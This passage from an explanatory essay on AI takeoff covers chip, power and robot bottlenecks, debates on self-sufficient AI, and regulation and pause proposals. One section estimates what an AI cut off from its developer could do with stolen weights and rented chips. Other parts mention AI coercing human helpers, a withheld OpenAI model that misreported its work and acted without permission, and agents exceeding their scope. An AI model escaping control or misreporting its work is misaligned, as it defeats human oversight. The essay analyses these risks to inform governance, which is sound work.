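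A longer gap would probably cost more, because customers can switch to a competitor that sells a better model. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, but Mowshowitz considers this poor by its standards and blames a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. He also interprets its stock-market filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is its core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company therefore has to use its best systems for research and also sell models good enough to keep the customers who fund that research. It could stop selling only if it expected the research to succeed before the money ran out.

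## Whether chips, power and robots keep people necessary

An AI company with money, data and automated researchers still runs on machines that people build and maintain. Miners, chip engineers, builders and electricians supply physical labour, which AI seems furthest from replacing. Whether AI could keep running without that labour is a separate question from whether the need for it slows AI's growth. For example, a technician who replaces failed parts in a data centre may be indispensable without slowing AI research at all.

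### From the mine to the data centre

Cotra sketches how AI gets its hardware in a post on Planned Obsolescence. For a current AI chip, the main steps are roughly these:

1. Miners dig very pure quartz, and factories turn it into wafers, which are thin discs of silicon.
2. A chip factory, or "fab", uses lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto the wafers with light, and then etches them. The most advanced of these machines all come from one Dutch company, ASML. Most leading AI chips come from fabs owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC.
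3. A packaging plant joins each processor to fast memory chips.
4. Builders and electricians put up a data centre, where technicians install the chips and their cooling.
5. Other crews build and maintain the power stations and the grid.

Building a fab is one of the slowest steps. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. A fab that TSMC began today would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

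Most of the next two years' chips therefore have to come from fabs that already exist or are well under way. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC's new fabs for 3-nanometre chips are scheduled for the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half in Arizona, and 2028 in Japan. TSMC is also converting older equipment to make these chips, but TechSoda expects supply to be tight for about three years. Packaging is another bottleneck. The technology site t.media reports that demand for TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is growing by roughly 80 per cent a year, and that the company is trying to triple its capacity.

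Power is slow to expand too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) models what would happen if AI could suddenly do all human work and investors rushed to automate industry. Even then, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. A single data centre could get its power sooner, since it needs only a small part of the total.

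Growth can be fast even when lead times are long. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Companies can achieve this by ordering chips and buildings years ahead. Lead times matter most when demand rises faster than anyone planned for, as it would in a sudden takeoff.

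### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) calls AI self-sufficient when the AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

The AI systems would first have to keep running by repairing and eventually replacing everything they run on. They would also have to grow, at first by making their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips, and eventually by building new mines, fabs and power stations. In the long run they would have to find new materials when old ones ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

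An AI that knew how to run a power station could still depend on people to do the work. Without them, the grid might fail before the AI could build the robots it needed. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between ability and use to last long, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough.

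In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee, in his debate with her, put the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's estimate comes partly from his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still far from common. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, so Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back.

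### Hands, repairs and numbers

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack good enough minds. Lee thinks their bodies fall short too, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we don't yet have sensors that could record the signals people use to do this, so AI can't learn from them. She also gave the usual reply that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

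Letting a person control the robot can separate the two explanations. If the person can do the job through the robot's body, the body is good enough and only the mind is missing. Binder points out that remotely controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built structures under water and performed surgery. This is good evidence that Cotra's view holds for many skilled tasks. But people chose those tasks because they suited remote control, or because nobody could safely be there, so they are weaker evidence that a cheap robot could do every job in a fab.

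Lee also worries about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

How much breakdowns matter depends on who does the repairs and how long they take. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If another robot can fix it in 10 hours, repairs use a tenth of the robots' labour. If fixing it takes 100 hours, the robots can only repair one another. Lee accepts that an AI could manage with robots that fail every week if it needed only a thousand of them. He also thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

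Both of them expect production to be fairly predictable once useful robots exist. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Their more useful estimate assumes that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand takes off at the end of 2027:

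| Humanoids produced per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if gear production expands aggressively and new factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Robot factories take six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into humanoid robots, current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 of them a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

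Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Building the first 100 million would take ten years at a steady 10 million a year, which fits his estimate, but less than four if production started at that rate and doubled every year. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which could keep production doubling. But their timetable starts with a leap in ability, and any delay in that leap would delay everything after it.

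### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

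The first answer depends on how profitable it would be to automate a fab's remaining human work. Lee wasn't sure it would be very profitable. He said fabs have probably automated most routine jobs already, and replacing the remaining workers might save their salaries without making the fab run much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply and experienced workers are hard to find elsewhere. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suggested that the main obstacle to building them might be that expertise is hard to pass on. If so, companies have a strong reason to teach that expertise to AI, though it may be among the hardest things to teach.

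The second answer depends on how much damage mistakes do. An AI that can test a machine setting in an hour could rediscover a lot. It would have more trouble if each test ruined weeks of production, or if the power station supplying the fab failed while the AI was still learning.

### The last one per cent

Lee argues that even if robots could run the fabs, people would still be needed for rare jobs elsewhere, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawling under a building to connect one, or fixing a problem at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work, but a person would still have to be at the mine for the remaining 1 per cent. He expects companies to keep using specialised robots alongside people, because a machine bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and sturdier than one that can walk around.

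Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of these jobs together. Early software handled arithmetic and chess separately, she says, but later models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from very broad training. Physical work has fewer ready-made examples to train on than written work, which weakens the comparison.

The few jobs that still require people are a much better argument that production will keep depending on people than that growth will be slow. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. It would still depend on those workers, though, and would stop if they all died.

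### Could AI do without robots?

Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots. A superintelligent system in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post she imagines AI eventually running on something like bacteria, which could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

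Lee doesn't rule out microscopic machines that copy themselves and run AI, but thinks they could take decades to develop. He notes that engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are possible, but Cotra and Lee say they disagree about how quickly even a superintelligence could design one that also runs AI.

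Their forecasts for self-sufficiency therefore depend partly on how fast capabilities grow. If software progress produced vastly superhuman AI scientists within a year or two, the long history of slow progress in robotics would be less useful for predicting what came next.

### People with cameras and earpieces

AI could reach a weaker milestone earlier, when it needs people only for unskilled physical work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people doing this work with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing to do it, though he hoped they wouldn't be.

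Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people would be needed. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee thought the scattered rare jobs would require far more people, possibly tens of millions.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole production chain, count the people it needs and track how the number falls. An AI that needed a million workers would need the cooperation of a large part of an industry, while one that needed a thousand might find enough volunteers or coerce people into helping.

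Both would also watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and spread. Lee considers them the best warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take this as evidence that people were still doing something essential. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the chain, whether or not the robots looked human.

According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, her median date for parity, the point when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, is early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. The post's own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader version of the production milestone that also includes everything needed to win wars.

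The gap between Cotra's dates is short because she predicts, on Planned Obsolescence, that automated research will in the meantime produce AI that learns new skills from orders of magnitude less data. Taking over chip production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

Her production date is hard to reconcile with her forecast for self-sufficiency, which she gave in the debate as a 50 per cent chance within ten years. If AI production reaches parity in 2032, machines should by then be able to keep some of it going without people. The two dates are consistent only if machines working alone would produce too little to replace whatever wears out, so that AI wouldn't yet be self-sufficient.

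### When better AI makes better chips

AI has to wait for chips, but it can also help improve them. Better AI helps design better chips, and once fabs have made them, data centres can run more AI or train more capable systems, which help design the next chips. AI can also help make *more* chips, by improving fabs or supplying the labour to build new ones.

This hardware loop is slower than the software loop, because a better chip has to be designed, manufactured, tested and installed. A new design can often be made in an existing fab, so it may avoid the three- to five-year wait for a new one, but large increases in the number of chips require new fabs.

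Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of this process AI drives:

| Type | What AI improves | What growth has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Also the manufacture and installation of new chips |
| Full stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Also new fabs, power stations and robots |

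Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They prove that growth in their model becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This feedback is partly technological, for example when better software helps chip researchers, and partly economic, because extra output pays for more research and computing power.

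Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.7 per cent through better software and 0.4 per cent through better chips. Either feedback loop would fade by itself, but together they return 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent, so growth accelerates. The length of each round still matters. If a round takes three months for software and two years for chips, software alone will have raised the original 1 per cent to only about 3.2 per cent when the first better chips arrive.

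Using estimates from past research, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating hardware research has an especially large effect, because returns there have diminished much more slowly than in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

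These percentages assume that scarce human work never becomes a bottleneck, however much work AI does. The four economists think such bottlenecks are important, because they make each extra AI worker add less, and growth then fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Even when growth meets their condition, it can take many decades to become extreme. The six-year result looks particularly optimistic beside Wei's figures, since six years is only enough to build and ramp up one new fab, or at best two in succession.

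### How fast could industry grow?

Binder argues that the physical economy could grow very fast without any new technology. He uses American government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each one owns. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, because there is little point in building many more factories when nobody would be available to work in them. If robots could do the work, an economy could put nearly all its output into more factories, machines and robots.

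He finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly matter.

These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few useful robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. His calculation also assumes that AI can do every physical job, so it doesn't resolve Lee's doubts about hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge. But it shows that if machines can replace workers everywhere, a shortage of raw materials is unlikely to keep growth slow for long.

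A developer that wanted to grow this fast would need help from existing companies. Suppose one AI company develops superintelligence six months before its competitors. It could try to build its own lithography machines, but ASML has the designs, the suppliers and the staff who know how to make them work. Some of that knowledge exists only in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and make a deal with a competitor.

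The developer could also buy ASML, hire away its engineers or outbid it for parts. A superintelligent system might be very good at persuasion, or might steal what it couldn't buy. But ASML built up its equipment from many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing that equipment would probably take months even with far better engineering. Makers of robots and raw materials have more competitors, so it is harder for them to hold out together.

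ASML's bargaining power therefore depends on how long the developer stays ahead. If competitors are six months behind, ASML loses little by waiting to sell to them. Suppliers and the governments that tax them would then get some of the gains from superintelligence, much as Hanson expected. If the developer can keep its lead for years, perhaps by sabotaging its rivals, ASML has nobody else to sell to.

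### Which stage do physical limits hold back?

Physical limits matter least at the start of a software-driven takeoff, because it can run on chips that companies already own. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months, which is less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

The number of chips could still determine how far the speed-up goes, especially if new ideas have to be tested in very large experiments. Once software approaches its limits, further growth has to come from better chips or more of them. Progress would then depend on how quickly fabs could make those chips and increase output.

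People would remain necessary throughout this period but might not slow it. Data-centre technicians and power-station crews would only have to keep doing their current jobs at the same pace, however fast the software improved. A shortage of labour would slow progress later, when companies wanted ten times as many data centres and power stations and there weren't enough people or robots to build them.

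Physical limits hold back impact takeoff more. A system could design a new battery in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to mine the materials, build the factory and make the batteries. Cotra's median forecasts put parity in AI research about two and a half years before parity in AI production. If full automation of research soon followed parity, a software takeoff as fast as the one in Chan and colleagues' example could be over by late 2031. At that point, chip and power production would still lose more if its human workers disappeared than if its AI did.

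## What happens if developers refuse to help

Suppose an AI company has automated its research and progress is speeding up. Its alarmed directors cut the system off from the company's computers and forbid anyone to restart it. Someone who expects AI to drive its own growth, as Yudkowsky did, would worry that the system could already get computing power elsewhere. If developers drive the growth instead, this company's progress stops, and what happens next depends on its competitors. Sceptics would expect the decision to matter least, because they never thought one system would get far ahead of the others.

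### What a system could do elsewhere

An AI system without access to its developer's computers would need a copy of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and chips to run them on. If it had the copy, how much research it could do would depend mostly on how many chips it could use.

Chan and colleagues divided the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the tokens that a day's research takes, and estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A system with one ten-thousandth of that computing power could still run 2,000, and leading AI companies employ only thousands. That computing power might cost only about $5 million, which is one ten-thousandth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

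| Share of OpenAI's capacity | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| One hundredth | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| One ten-thousandth | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| One millionth | 2 | 20 | 200 |

The low and high estimates allow for a tenfold error in the number of tokens that a day's research takes, but both assume that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much, one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would support 20 automated researchers instead of 2,000. The token figure also comes from runs of no more than eight hours, so 2,000 automated researchers might not achieve what 2,000 people can together over several months.

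In this calculation, all the computing power goes into thinking and none into experiments. Suppose the system also had one ten-thousandth of a large company's experiment compute. Greenblatt's formula for research speed implies that its 2,000 researchers would progress about one sixtieth as fast as 2,000 equally good researchers at the company (10,000^0.45 is about 63). The formula is only a rough guide at such extremes, and the gap would be wider if labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

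Training a successor would be harder still. If a training run takes a company three months on a tenth of its machines, the same run would take 250 years on one ten-thousandth of them. Software would have to become about 250 times as efficient to bring that down to a year. That is eight doublings, which would take the field three years at its recent pace of one every 4.5 months, and the system would be working much more slowly. The system could try to improve its existing weights with further training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much that can improve them.

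The system might also earn money to rent more chips. If 2,000 expert workers cost $5 million a year to run, each has to earn only $2,500 to cover that. If each earned $25,000, the system could afford ten times as much computing power the following year. But customers would pay that much only if they couldn't get similar work for less. Once developers sell AI of the same quality, competition will push the price down towards the cost of the chips. The system would also need somebody to rent it the machines, so it would still depend on an institution's permission, though no longer its developer's.

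Some of these limits will weaken as AI needs less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in 2025 models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier AI within a year. And if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could train and run on a single card, a shortage of chips would hardly matter. Without a large cluster, though, today's kind of AI could probably keep working but couldn't improve nearly as fast as a developer could improve it.

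Chan and colleagues describe how AI agents sometimes acted outside their assigned scope in 2026. This is evidence that withholding permission may not stop a system from acting, but not that the system could support itself afterwards.

### How much time one refusal buys

A system in this position could grow much faster if another company or a government gave it a large cluster. It would then still depend on some developer's help, though not its own developer's. Competitors can also continue AI progress without a copy of the system by building similar ones.

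Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, give a rough idea of how soon others would catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out.

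The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies didn't, a Chinese model that anyone can download would be about three months behind where the Americans stopped.

The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. In cybersecurity, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months that summer for an earlier model, down from six to ten for older releases. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Companies can more easily prepare a model for a public test, so the private results may better predict how it would do on unfamiliar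 work.

Such figures measure how long ago the leaders passed a certain level, which can differ from how long the followers would need to catch up if the leaders stopped. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has figures for both. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Closed models take 5.5 months to double the length of task they can handle, so they were at the open models' level about 4.4 months earlier. But open models double theirs every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about three months if closed models stopped improving.

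This assumes that open models would keep improving at the same pace, but their developers may learn a lot from the leaders. Some companies train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and would have no better models to copy once the leaders stopped. Raschka also notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so they may be further ahead than they appear. But a competitor with its own closed model could be much closer behind them than any open-weight developer. One company's refusal would therefore probably delay progress by months, and the exact number depends on how much the followers rely on the leaders.

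Publishing a model's weights also permanently ends the developer's power to refuse. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that people who download a model can customise it and run it privately, and that its provider can't change it or shut it down. This has benefits for users as well as risks. A hospital can keep its data on its own machines, and a small company needn't worry that its supplier will withdraw the model. But the developer can't enforce restrictions on other people's copies or stop anyone from using them for AI research.

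Anyone who wants to run a published model still needs chips. Cloud companies can refuse to rent them out and governments can restrict their sale, so the power to refuse passes to whoever controls the chips. Refusal does little to stop someone who needs only a few machines, but much more to stop someone who wants to train a frontier model. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban couldn't have recalled the copies people already had.

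### Companies that held back in 2026

OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had done, and more likely to continue with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

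OpenAI's decision to cancel external deployment of one model is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that a company would stop AI from growing more capable. OpenAI turned to making its future models safer, but it kept developing them and expected them to be even more capable. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

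At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a broader kind of restraint in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

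OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large mass of writing. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

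perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing between eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Under Pachocki's plan, each company could individually adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures. The company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

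Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doubts that perplexity would work well as a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thinks that companies could easily game the measure and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

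A limit on perplexity might also fail to slow takeoff because a company could still run as many copies of a permitted model as it could afford. The company could find ways to run the model with less computing power, use the savings to run more copies, and have those copies look for further savings. Its research could speed up for some time before it trained a model that crossed the limit. To prevent this, companies would have to limit how they use models internally as well as which models they train.

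*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the legislation suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic plans to voluntarily admit such evaluators from several organisations and let them check its safety practices and report incidents.

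In late 2026 the leaders of two competing companies said they wanted to slow down under some conditions. Neither company can achieve much by slowing down alone, but an agreement between them could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers lose out. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued all four companies, alleging that their leaders had formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

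Pachocki's plan may carry less legal risk, because each company would adopt the limits individually. But the lawsuit is about public statements of support, so companies may hesitate to announce even separate promises until a court or regulator tells them what they may do. Caution about discussing a slowdown will make it harder for each company to know whether the others have slowed down.

### Rules for systems that never leave the company

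Governments could require a company to stop or slow its research, but they would first need to know what it was doing. When a company sells a model, users, journalists and researchers find problems and talk about them, but the public gets no such reports about a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that most covered internal use in some way, but not clearly or fully.

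| Rules | How they treat internal use | What regulators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Probably cover it, because the Act includes putting a system into service for "own use" | General safety procedures and serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Covers "extensive" internal use but doesn't define it | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; most serious incidents within 15 days |
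| New York's RAISE Act | Same undefined term; developers must also register | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; most serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed federal AIREA bill | Bans deployment by companies that don't comply, but defines deployment as release outside the company | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The first difficulty is that the laws' boundaries are unclear. The European law exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover an AI that helps to develop commercial models, but no court has ruled on this. In California and New York, a company could disagree with the regulator about when experiments with a new model had become "extensive" use.

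Internal systems also change continuously. A company might assess a system in January, then spend February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to other tools. If the company judges each change too small to report, regulators may not learn the combined effect of the changes until the next quarterly summary. This delay will matter more if research accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. At that rate, the three months between reports would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace.

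The most basic problem is that regulators often have to know about a system before they can ask about it. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a company's code and model weights, but they might not know that the company had a system worth examining. New York's register would identify the companies to watch but not the systems they were running. The quarterly summaries help, but regulators have no independent way to check them.

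Chan and colleagues found much the same problem in September 2026, writing that mandatory reporting either covered AI research inside companies inadequately or didn't specify what companies had to measure. They suggested that outsiders could evaluate systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An inspector could see a system change from week to week without relying on the company's summary.

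### Slowing everyone down

Information alone doesn't slow anything, so Chan and colleagues also propose ways to control the pace. As well as limits on how fast capabilities may grow, they suggest that governments consider:

- **Conditions for continuing.** A company could expand automated research only while it had adequate safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of its AI researchers.
- **Ways to check compliance.** Companies and countries would need evidence that the others were keeping an agreement.
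- **Oversight of data centres.** Officials and data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research workloads without switching off everything else.
- **Isolation.** Companies could have to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that systems couldn't copy themselves or their results elsewhere.

These measures address different ways refusal could fail. Isolation makes it harder for a system to get help elsewhere, while compliance checks let a company stop with less risk of losing its lead to a competitor. Data-centre oversight also covers people running open-weight models, if they need enough chips to be noticed. These measures would do little to stop a model that could improve itself on a few ordinary computers.

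A pause could also be followed by faster growth. The world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. If a one-year pause stopped AI research but not chip production, companies would have more than three times as much computing power when they resumed. They could then make up some of the lost time, unless the pause had also slowed the building of data centres or produced better ways to control AI.

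Chan and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Slower research would delay AI's benefits, which they think could include medical cures arriving years or decades earlier. A government could also abuse the power to pause research. They give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow down every company except one it favours, which could then pull further ahead.
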